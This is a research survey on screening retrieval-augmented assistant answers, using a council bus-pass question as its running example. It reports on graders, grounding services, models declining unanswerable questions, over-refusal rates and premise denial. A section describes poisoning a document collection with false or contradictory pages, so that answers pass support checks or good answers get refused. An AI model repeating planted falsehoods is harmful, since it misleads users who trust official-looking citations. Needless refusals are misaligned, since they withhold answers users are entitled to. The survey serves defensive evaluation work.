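The next test let each grader release only the answers it scored highest. At 30% coverage, where the gate answers 30 of every 100 questions, 16.4% of the answers SURE-RAG released lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. That is about five unsupported answers among the 30, compared with about eight. SURE-RAG's advantage was small at 50% coverage (36.0% against 37.8%) and gone at 70% (54.6% against 53.5%). This may be partly because only about a third of the test answers seem, from these figures, to have been supported, so any grader that released 70% of them would have to release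 mostly unsupported ones.

The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a set of answers labelled sound or unsound. GPT-4o scored 0.739 at identifying the unsound answers, against 0.334 for SURE-RAG and 0.486 for the best of the simpler combining rules. Only GPT-4o was right on 291 examples, and only SURE-RAG was right on 113. Qiu and colleagues attribute the reversal to HaluBench's longer and more natural answers, different labelling scheme and unfamiliar subjects. SURE-RAG had trained on examples like those in the HotpotQA test, whereas GPT-4o had no special training for either test. A council's drafts would probably resemble HaluBench answers more closely than short HotpotQA answers with one fact removed, so a council should test a trained grader on its own questions before relying on it.

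### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the question, the passages, usually the draft, and instructions for assessing them. It can return a label, a score or an explanation. Because it reads all the passages at once, it can combine facts from different ones, as the Rodney King claim requires. An operator can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, without training a model.

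*The RAT* (2026) prints the instructions for two judges. The first gets the question and the documents and must say whether the documents are sufficient, answering "Yes" or "No" without explanation. The second also gets the answer and must consider whether it addresses every aspect of the question and provides only correct information from the documents. A "No" from the second judge is harder to use because it could mean that the answer is incomplete or unsupported. Separate verdicts would be more useful for a gate, since an incomplete but supported answer may still be worth releasing.

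*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts the cost of one judgement at about $0.014 with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for roughly 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 400 of output. At that price, judging 100,000 answers would cost about $1,400. Delay may matter more to users. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) criticises large judges for taking several seconds, giving inconsistent verdicts and being sensitive to prompt wording. It proposes a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, that gives its verdict in a single token and reportedly matches the performance of leading models.

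*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* combines the two approaches by having a small checker examine each claim first and a large model take over only when the checker is unsure. The two models are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, so passing some claims to the large model can be more accurate than using either model alone.

Bad instructions can make a judge's results misleading. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency. A judge compared the assistant's answers with what human staff had done to resolve the same problems. The assistant could suggest fixes but not carry them out, and the judge's instructions caused it to mark the assistant down for this. The judge reported a hallucination rate of 60%, which mostly reflected this penalty. The team discovered the problem when people reviewed 20 of the verdicts.

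The team then rewrote the instructions, and people found about 76% of the next 21 verdicts sound. In one of the remaining cases, the assistant's answer matched the recorded solution almost word for word, but the 744-billion-parameter judge model failed it under both sets of instructions. This judge compared answers with past solutions, not retrieved passages, and 21 verdicts are too few for a precise error rate. Still, reading a few dozen verdicts takes little effort, and here it exposed a mistake that would have made the whole evaluation misleading.

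### Asking the model to rate its own passages

The model that writes the answers can also rate the passages, which takes less compute. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, tested a prompt for rating how well the passages support answering the question, from 0 to 1. The rating takes one extra call to the model, which Lathkar's system made for about 75% of questions. It skipped the call when the draft's wording already seemed confident enough.

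The ratings helped with simple factual questions, where a failed search usually means the answer is absent from the passages. They were much less useful for questions with several steps. Lathkar's example is a question about the birth year of the director of the studio where an artist recorded a debut album. The search might return the artist's list of albums and some biographies of directors, but nothing that connects the two. The model rates both groups of relevant passages between 0.7 and 0.9, even though the missing link makes the question impossible to answer from them.

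The model can make this mistake because the prompt calls for an overall impression. A stricter prompt could have the model list the facts needed and the passage that establishes each one. For the bus pass, the list would include the hours of the disabled person's pass, which no passage establishes.

Lathkar also measured how well the ratings predicted which of 1,800 questions would get a better answer from a more elaborate search that uses a map of the relations between people, places and things. The AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. A classifier that used only features of the question reached 0.537. This is only an indirect test of whether the ratings detect missing evidence, because a better search can improve an answer for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that an operator shouldn't use such ratings alone to decide when to search again.

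Two other signals from the model had similar problems. The wording of the draft, including hedges such as "I believe", scored 0.478 on the same prediction task. The other signal was agreement among three drafts written for the same question. When the model could draw on its training, it sometimes gave nearly identical answers to questions that needed a better search. When it had to rely on the passages, the three drafts could also get a high agreement score by all saying the answer was unclear. A gate that released drafts because they agreed would wrongly release an answer in the first case and release a non-answer in the second.

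### Commercial grounding checks

Cloud companies sell support checks under the name "grounding" or "groundedness". An operator sends the draft and the passages to the service and receives a score or verdict, without training or running its own grader.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's check, which returns two scores, one for whether the sources support the response and one for whether the response is relevant to the question. The operator can set a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. With both at 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either. A setting of 1 is invalid because it would block everything. The operator can also have the service report its findings without blocking responses, which is useful for a trial run.

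In one of Amazon's examples, which resembles the bus-pass problem, a bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card payments, and a user asks about the card's transaction charge. The answer "23.99%" should fail the grounding check because the source gives that number for a different charge. The relevance score covers answers that don't address the question, such as "The capital of the UK is London" in reply to a question about Japan, even if the source fully supports them.

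The service evaluates all the sources together, so support can come from several passages. Its Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard version accepts responses that include reasoning or conversation, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for those uses. The same response can score differently in the two versions, so operators who switch need to retest their thresholds. Streaming shows users an answer while the model is still writing it, so an irrelevant response can reach them before the service marks it as irrelevant.

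Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a score from 0 to 1 that roughly matches the share of claims that the sources support. The service treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly true claim as unsupported. In one example, the answer is "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet." The sources support the first sentence but not the second, because Brad Pitt wasn't in the film. The answer scores 0.54, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would release it.

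Punctuation can therefore change the result. The bus-pass draft is one sentence, so the unsupported words "at any time" should make the whole claim fail. If the model had written "Yes, your pass is free. You can use it at any time," about half the claims would have support, and the score would probably be near 0.5. An operator can avoid this by turning on the optional scores for individual claims and requiring every claim to pass. Google's separate citation threshold, 0.6 by default, sets how strongly a source must match a claim before the service cites it. The service is designed to respond in under half a second, which is fast enough to check every answer.

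Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a fast mode that gives a yes-or-no verdict and a slower one that explains which parts of the text lack support. It also returns the unsupported text and its share of the answer, from 0 to 1. That share is a poor basis for a threshold, because a few words can make a long answer wrong. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the sources, such as changing an interest rate from 5% to 4.5% if the source gives 4.5%. For the bus pass, it would have no correct hours to insert, so the best it could do is remove the claim. Microsoft has optimised the check for English only.

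The three companies' guides give no error rates for these checks, and the companies' scores are not interchangeable. A Google score of 0.7 means roughly that 70% of the sentences are supported, while a higher threshold in Amazon's check requires greater confidence that the response is grounded. A council that changes supplier would have to set its threshold again, using real questions from its users and judgments from staff who know the rules.

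## How reliably models and graders notice missing evidence

A separate grader adds time and cost to every answer. An operator could avoid both if the model that writes the drafts reliably declined whenever the passages didn't support an answer. Tests published between 2024 and 2026 show that models do this unevenly, and that teaching them to decline more often can make them decline questions they could have answered. Graders also make mistakes, so an operator has to weigh the grader's errors against the model's.

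### Do models decline when evidence is missing?

Joren and colleagues tested three leading models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions from three benchmarks. When the passages supplied with a question were insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially if the question needed several facts. Any correct answers they gave despite insufficient passages probably came mostly from facts learned in training.

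These models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. The share declined fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of the drop is welcome, because the passages often contained the answer. The rest may come from the overconfidence that Rashtchian and Juan suspected.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of gap models miss. They took questions that leading models could answer and had language models damage the question or the passages in one of six ways. The table illustrates each with an invented bus-pass case.

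| Defect | Bus-pass example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A passage gives hours for "the pass" without saying which pass |
| Contradiction | One page says the disabled person's pass is valid all day, another says only after 9:30 |
| Missing information | No passage gives the hours |
| False premise | The user asks about a "gold pass", but the passages say the council issues only two passes, neither of them gold |
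| Wrong level of detail | The user asks for the average wait across the network, but the passages cover two stops |
| Opinion or prediction | The user asks which pass is nicer, but the passages only list rules |

Each defect had three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the model should still answer, which tests whether it is too cautious. At the two higher levels, it should refuse and correctly identify the defect.

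Among the leading models, the best refusal accuracy was 73.0% on single-document questions (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% on multi-document questions (DeepSeek-R1). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1% on the multi-document questions. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy on single-document questions by less than one percentage point.

These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Models tended to call every defect "missing information", which was also one of the easier defects to identify. Any refusal is enough for a gate, although the right reason would help to repair the defect. An expert who reviewed 180 tests from each set rejected about 7% of the single-document tests and 12% of the others as faulty.

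### Results for newer models

More recent models still differ widely in how reliably they notice missing evidence. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 of them on questions about the video game Minecraft, using a search over a copy of the game's wiki from March 31, 2025. For 300 of the questions, the wiki documented the subject of the answer only after that date, so the search could return related passages but not the answer. The copy did contain the answers to another 700. The table shows results for six of the models after one search that returned five passages.

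| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% |

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to how often a model declined correctly. An upgrade can therefore make an assistant worse at declining unanswerable questions. Qwen3 32B declined 52.3% of them, well above the newer Qwen3.5 27B. Google's Gemma family improved, from 71.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 83.3% for Gemma 4 31B. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show whether they do better.

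Some models denied that something existed when their sources just didn't mention it, a mistake that looks like caution. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore give none. The game had added the item after the wiki's cut-off date. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no evidence that the item didn't exist. After one search, such denials made up 13.8% of replies to unanswerable questions. A council's assistant could make the same mistake about a bus pass launched last month, and a user might well believe it.

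On average, the models declined 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without passages and 56.4% with them. This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that passages make models decline less often. The results most likely differ because Joren and colleagues counted all questions, including many that the passages answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that the passages did not answer. That may not fully explain the difference, because insufficient passages made the older Gemma model in Rashtchian and Juan's test answer wrongly far more often. The effect of passages probably depends on the model and its instructions.

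### What an added instruction changes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tried this in a pilot with 30 cases. Each question had three parts, and in most cases the reference text covered only one or two of them. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a 70% average is enough.

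With no instruction about how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added two sentences telling the models to answer only from the text and to point out any gap. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold 7% of the parts that the text did cover, while Haiku withheld none.

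The model still made the subtler error of overstating the text. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The words "at any time" in the bus-pass draft are a similar overstatement, because they turn a free pass into an unrestricted one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the instructed replies and found added claims in 17% of the parts that Haiku's text covered and 19% of those that Llama's covered.

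One person wrote all 30 cases, and the texts were short, so a real assistant may not match these rates. Such an instruction also protects less against misleading passages, the subject of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). Still, it takes only minutes to add, so operators should try it before paying for anything else.

Other prompts can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested SuRe, a prompting method that assumes the passages contain the answer. On one benchmark, SuRe reduced the share of unanswerable questions that a DeepSeek model declined from 76% to 1%.

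### Refusing when an answer was possible

A model can catch nearly every case of missing evidence by refusing too often. In the single-document tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other (a correlation of −0.78). *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that models differ widely in how often they decline answerable questions, and that smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B are especially prone to it.

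Irrelevant passages can cause a different kind of over-refusal. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports tests on small models from 2024. Without passages, Qwen 2.5 7B declined none of the questions it knew the answers to. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5% of them. If one of the ten passages was useful, it declined none.

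Zhou and colleagues treat those refusals as errors because the model could have answered the questions correctly. A council that releases only supported answers would want all of those refusals, since the ten irrelevant passages didn't support any answer. By that standard, the model refused far too rarely. It answered about 64% of all the questions when it had only irrelevant passages, and only 17% of those answers were right.

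An operator should therefore check how a study defines over-refusal before using its figures. The term may include refusals to answer questions that the model could answer from memory, or only refusals to answer questions that the passages could answer. A support check counts only the second kind as false refusals.

### Training a model to decline

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of training Qwen to decline. In R-tuning, the model learns to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. In one form of in-context fine-tuning, the training examples also contain irrelevant passages, and the model learns to answer if it can do so correctly and to decline otherwise.

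| Qwen 2.5 7B | Known questions declined, ten irrelevant passages | All questions declined, one useful passage among ten |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 7.0% |
| In-context fine-tuning, irrelevant passages only | 27.0% | 23.0% |

The last column matters more to a council, because in those cases the passages contained the evidence. In-context fine-tuning seemed to help when all the passages were irrelevant, but it made the model decline almost a quarter of the questions that a passage could answer. The share of replies that were either correct answers or proper refusals fell from 86.3% to 78.7%. The model may have learned to ignore passages altogether because it was trained only with irrelevant ones.

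GRACE, the training method from Zhao and colleagues, tries to avoid this by mixing the two situations. Half of the training examples include the passages with the answer. In the rest, software replaces those passages with others that don't contain it. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or flag that the evidence is insufficient. It then earns a reward in stages:

1. A reply in the wrong format earns nothing.
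2. A reply in the right format that makes the wrong decision about sufficiency earns 0.5.
3. A reply that correctly flags insufficient evidence earns 1.5.
4. A reply that correctly treats the evidence as sufficient earns 1.5, plus a bonus that depends on how closely its quotation and answer match the reference.

The model therefore can't score higher by guessing when the evidence is missing. The table shows the results on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and on HotpotQA.

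| Model and benchmark | Unanswerable: correctly flagged, before and after | Answerable: correctly answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 42.2% → 74.9% | 78.8% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 60.8% → 66.2% | 89.5% → 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 30.7% → 74.5% | 70.6% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 89.2% → 44.6% | 27.4% → 88.9% |

Three of the four rows show a clear improvement with little or no downside. In the fourth, Llama declined most questions before training, whether or not it had the evidence. Training corrected this, but the model then missed more than half of the cases where evidence was missing. An operator who trained a model this way would need to measure both columns on its own questions.

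GRACE also lets the model guess from memory after flagging a gap, as long as it adds a warning. A council would have to remove the guess before the user saw the reply. Since the flag is a fixed marker in the text, software can do this easily.

Other attempts have been less successful. When Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with the answer "I don't know", the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained to decline. One, Trust-Align 3B, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. They concluded that this training had moved the models along the existing trade-off without improving it.

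### How the search affects refusals

Searching again can make a model less likely to decline. In a second version of the Minecraft test, models that judged their passages insufficient could search up to two more times. The average rate at which models correctly declined fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

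The extra text alone may cause this, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the rate. A second search for the bus-pass hours could therefore backfire by returning more pages about the older person's pass, which is another reason to check the new draft.

Changing the search method may help models notice missing evidence. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogicalRAG, in which the model writes keyword queries with AND, OR and NOT, such as *"disabled person's pass" AND hours*. Unlike a vector search, a keyword search can return nothing, and an empty result is easier for a model to interpret.

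Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-Plus writing the queries and answers, the system refused to answer 82.8% of the questions, compared with 76.7% for a search that combined keywords and vectors. Wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%. In the remaining cases, the model answered correctly even though the evidence was gone.

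The gain doesn't seem to come from general caution, because the two systems were almost equally accurate on answerable questions over the whole of Wikipedia (71.7% and 71.6%). Zeng and colleagues think the clearer failures explain it, but they didn't test this separately. Keyword search can also mislead a council's assistant, because a search only for "bus pass" can return nothing even when the council has a page about "concessionary travel". LogicalRAG was also less accurate than the combined search on the smaller MuSiQue collection (59.5% against 66.2%).

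### How often graders are right

Joren and colleagues tested how well graders judge whether passages contain enough information to answer a question, using 115 cases that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels in 93.0% of cases when given one worked example and in 87.0% without it. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper grader, agreed in 87.8%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and many passages mentioned the right names but not the answer. Because there were only 115 cases, the best grader's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

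The group then tested its proposal to combine a sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, using FLAMe as the grader. Compared with using the estimate alone at the same coverage, this raised the share of released answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The share did not rise for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue. FLAMe was the weaker grader, and it judged long passages in separate pieces, so it could miss evidence split between two of them. A better grader might produce larger gains.

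Checking a draft is harder than spotting an absent fact. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of the instructed replies by hand and compared the labels with those of two judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 20 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. Most disagreements were about whether a reply had strengthened the text, and some were Mohammadi's own mistakes. Haiku beat Llama on the uninstructed replies when Haiku was the judge, but the two were indistinguishable when Sonnet was.

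A model that grades its own work may be too lenient. In those uninstructed replies, the Haiku judge found added claims in 25% of the covered parts of Haiku's own replies, while the Sonnet judge found them in 56%. For Llama's replies, the Haiku judge found them in 26% and the Sonnet judge in 41%. The wider gap for Haiku's replies could reflect leniency towards its own work, but Mohammadi notes that Haiku and Llama also write differently.

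Muhamed and colleagues found a related bias when models checked test items. On average, models approved 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of those written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception, approving 75.7% of its own items and 97.3% of the others. The models were judging the quality of test questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about how they check whether sources support an answer. Even so, using a different model as the grader is a sensible precaution.

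A grader can also give a reply a lower score for admitting that information is missing. RAGAS, a widely used tool, scores the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. In Mohammadi's test, it gave all 20 replies less than full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. One reason is that it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A gate that required a full RAGAS score could block the reply "You can get a free pass, but I cannot confirm the hours", which is the best answer the bus-pass passages support.

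### A separate grader or a better-trained model?

A well-trained model can write a useful partial answer, whereas a gate can only release a draft, block it or send it back. Training also adds no step to each answer. But many operators rent their model and can't retrain it, and those who can may get the same result as Llama on HotpotQA.

A separate grader works with any model, and the operator can adjust its threshold without affecting how the model writes. The operator can also keep the same grader when changing models, which matters because an upgrade can lower the rate of declining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models can detect that a question lacks essential information and still answer it. Training narrowed the gap between detecting and abstaining but did not close it. The paper studied incomplete questions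 rather than incomplete retrieved passages, but the same weakness in an assistant would let unsupported drafts through. With a gate, the software blocks the draft when the grader finds that evidence is missing, even if the writing model has produced an answer.

None of these studies compares a grader with a trained model on the same questions and at the same cost. As a rough example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and the passages lack the answer to 200 of them. The model declines 70% of those 200, about the rate for GPT-5 mini in the Minecraft test, so it writes 60 unsupported drafts. For simplicity, assume it writes supported drafts for the other 800. A grader that judges both kinds correctly 93% of the time would stop 56 of the 60 unsupported drafts, reducing the share of released answers without support from 7% to less than 1%, but it would also wrongly block 56 of the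 800 supported drafts.

The same grader is much more useful with a weaker model. If the model declined only 13% of the 200, the grader would stop about 162 unsupported drafts, with the same 56 false refusals. If the model declined 95%, the grader would stop only nine. These figures assume that the grader and the model make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other, and the grader would then stop fewer unsupported drafts.

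For most councils in 2026, the case for a separate grader is stronger. Few of the models tested come close to declining 95% of unanswerable questions while still answering the rest, and an operator can't tell which ones do from their size or age. The added instruction is also worth having, because it leaves fewer gaps for the grader to catch. If a council's own tests showed that its model almost never answered without evidence, the grader could block more good answers than bad ones, and the council might reasonably do without it.

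## False, outdated and planted sources

A support check doesn't test whether the passages are right, so even a perfect grader will approve a draft that repeats the wrong hours from a council page. The user then sees a wrong answer with a link to an official page and has good reason to believe it.

### Outdated guidance

False passages on a public body's website are more likely to be outdated than malicious. In England, people get an older person's bus pass at State Pension age, according to GOV.UK's page *Apply for an older person's bus pass*. That age rises from 66 to 67 between April 2026 and April 2028, as the government confirmed in *State Pension age review*. A council page that gives the age as 66 was correct in March 2026 but will be wrong by April 2028 unless someone updates it.

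Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. They asked models each question without documents and then with one document that gave the old answer, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. For GPT-5.5, this happened to 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine but only 12 of 46 in law.

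Prompt instructions can also make models more likely to repeat outdated information. On medical questions, an old document under a neutral heading overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Telling a model to answer only from the passages, which works well against invented claims, probably has a similar side effect. It is still a good instruction for a council, but it makes keeping the pages up to date more important. With a current document in place of the old one, each of the six open models tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions.

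### Rules for another place or year

A page can be accurate but not apply to the user. The bus pass starts at 60 in Wales, and Londoners get free travel at 60, but only within London. A 61-year-old in Leeds who was given the Welsh rule would apply for a pass they can't get yet.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on a given date. When a model had answered a question correctly without any passage, adding a true passage about a different year, place or entity led to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding a false passage about the right year, place or entity did so in 75.4%. One model, OLMo 2 13B, did much worse than the others with the true passages, and excluding it lowers the 29.3% to 20.6%.

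A support check can catch a page for the wrong region, unlike a false page, because a rule for Wales doesn't support a claim about Leeds. But the grader needs to know which region the passage covers. If the software puts the heading "Wales" in one passage and "You can get a bus pass when you reach 60" in the next, the second passage will seem to support the answer. An operator can prevent this by attaching the region and date to every passage. Even then, a model used as the grader may miss the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked their models whether these true but inapplicable passages applied to the question, the models rejected only 62.4% of them, although every passage stated its scope.

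### Pages that disagree

Large collections of documents contradict themselves. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia. Their software flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The rate is at least 3.3%, since the software will have missed some. Over half the contradictions in a larger set they collected were about numbers. A council's website is far smaller, but many of its users' questions are also about numbers, such as fees, ages and opening hours.

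If the search returns both the right page and a wrong one, their order can affect the answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models gave the false answer in 3.9% of cases when the correct passage came first and in 38.1% when the false passage came first. Search software ranks pages by relevance, so an old page that uses the same words as the user could easily come first. A gate that treats contradictory passages as insufficient would stop the draft, but only if the search finds both pages.

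### GRAB-RAG: missing and misleading evidence compared

The clearest test of what happens when the only evidence is false comes from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, in which Yohanes Setiawan introduces a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 1,000 questions from two existing benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and asks the same question with different sets of five passages:

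- **Supportive:** all five come from the evidence for the answer, with repeats where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three come from the evidence, and two are on topic but don't contain the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are on topic, and none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage gives a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four are on topic without an answer.

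For example, Anne Archer replaces Tami Lynn as the singer of a song in one passage. Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean replacement like this. A model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two. Setiawan tried five policies on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives averages over the models and both sets of questions. "Correct answers lost" is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction to abstain, but declined under the policy in that row.

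| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Same, and abstain if they are insufficient | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Same, reasoning step by step first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
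| Entailment check | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. One misleading passage made them answer 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name and only 3% were correct. The models were instructed to check whether the passages contain enough to answer the question, and a misleading passage does. Reasoning about the same question for longer changed little.

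Setiawan didn't test a gate that checks whether the sources support the draft. Such a gate would presumably release answers that repeat the planted false name, because a passage supports them. It should stop many of the other wrong answers, which match neither the truth nor the planted name.

The last two policies use the model's memory. In the conflict check, the model answers once with the passages and once without them, and the software abstains if the two answers differ. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the answer from the passages stands. This check cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers, mainly because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, they got only 12% of the 532 questions right, so a confident wrong memory often made the software abstain even when the passage was sound.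 Different wordings of the same answer can also count as a conflict.

The entailment check compares each passage with the answer the model gives without retrieval, and abstains if any passage contradicts that answer. It lost fewer correct answers (31.0%) and stopped misleading ones about as well. It fails when the model already gives the same wrong answer as the false passage, because the two don't conflict.

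Setiawan also tested how much the entailment check depends on the model's memory by replacing Llama's remembered answers on Natural Questions with the correct ones, which a live assistant couldn't do. With supportive passages, the share of correct answers lost by the check fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the check still let through only 6.9% of the misleading questions. But it lost 58.3% of correct answers with degraded passages, so poor memory doesn't explain all of its losses.

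### Do larger models resist false passages better?

The GRAB-RAG models have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and were compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. Many assistants use far larger models, which store more facts and might detect false passages more often. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest models in two older families resisted false statements four times as well as the smallest, but the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

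Results for commercial models vary widely. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave models 2,250 questions with altered passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% correctly, and three Claude models between 76% and 79%. But Gemini had written the alterations, which may have made them more convincing to Gemini than to Claude. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models resisted misleading context less well than smaller ones, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56%. Its misleading material was mostly worked examples that taught a wrong rule, which are quite different from a council's web pages.

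The 41.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a large commercial model. But using a large model doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 no longer answered many medical questions correctly after it was given a single old document.

### Tampering with the collection

Someone who can add or edit documents can cause these failures on purpose. A false page can lead the assistant to give false answers that pass the support check and cite the council's own site, and a page that contradicts a correct one can make it refuse needlessly. The person might be an outsider, a supplier or a member of staff, and the risk is greater if the collection includes text from the public.

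Needless refusals are easy to overlook because they look like caution. Wang and colleagues also tried instructing models to use only applicable passages and to abstain if they conflicted. The models chose the right answer 91.3% of the time when given only the correct passage, but abstained in 44.5% of cases when a false passage was added. They were following the instruction, and a council would probably prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, but a user with a simple question about a bus pass still gets no answer. A stricter gate can't solve this, because it would make it easier to block good answers by planting a contradiction. An unexplained rise in refusals can be a sign of planted sources.

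### Defences and their costs

The most basic defence is to control what enters the collection. The operator can admit only pages from named publishers, require a second person to approve changes, and keep a log so that staff can remove a bad page and trace the answers that used it. This takes staff time, and the assistant can answer fewer questions from a smaller collection. It is the best protection against outsiders, but it does not catch approved pages that are out of date or stop someone from misusing an approved account.

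According to *Retire outdated content*, the guidance for GOV.UK's editors, a withdrawn page stays at the same address with a banner at the top. It no longer appears in the site's own search, but Google still lists it. An assistant that copied the page's text without the banner could treat it as current.

**Dates and versions** help with outdated pages. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an ordinary vector search can't separate two versions of a rule that are identical except that one says "30 days" and the other "60 days". It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about changing documents, compared with 58% for a plain assistant.

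Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler method, which reorders the search results by the score

*s* = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the text includes a statement that it supersedes something. Suppose the oldest page has a similarity of 0.80 and the newest 0.78. The old page scores 0.40 and the new one 0.89, so the new one ranks higher. With accurate dates, the method lowered the rate of errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, although the rate stayed above 50% in all four tests. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

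A publication date also doesn't show when a rule stopped applying. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old document and the current date, the two largest open models switched to the new answer in only six and seven of 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, both switched in at least 47. A council should record an end date for each rule as well as the page's date. Someone has to keep those dates correct, and they won't help if the council changes the hours without updating the page.

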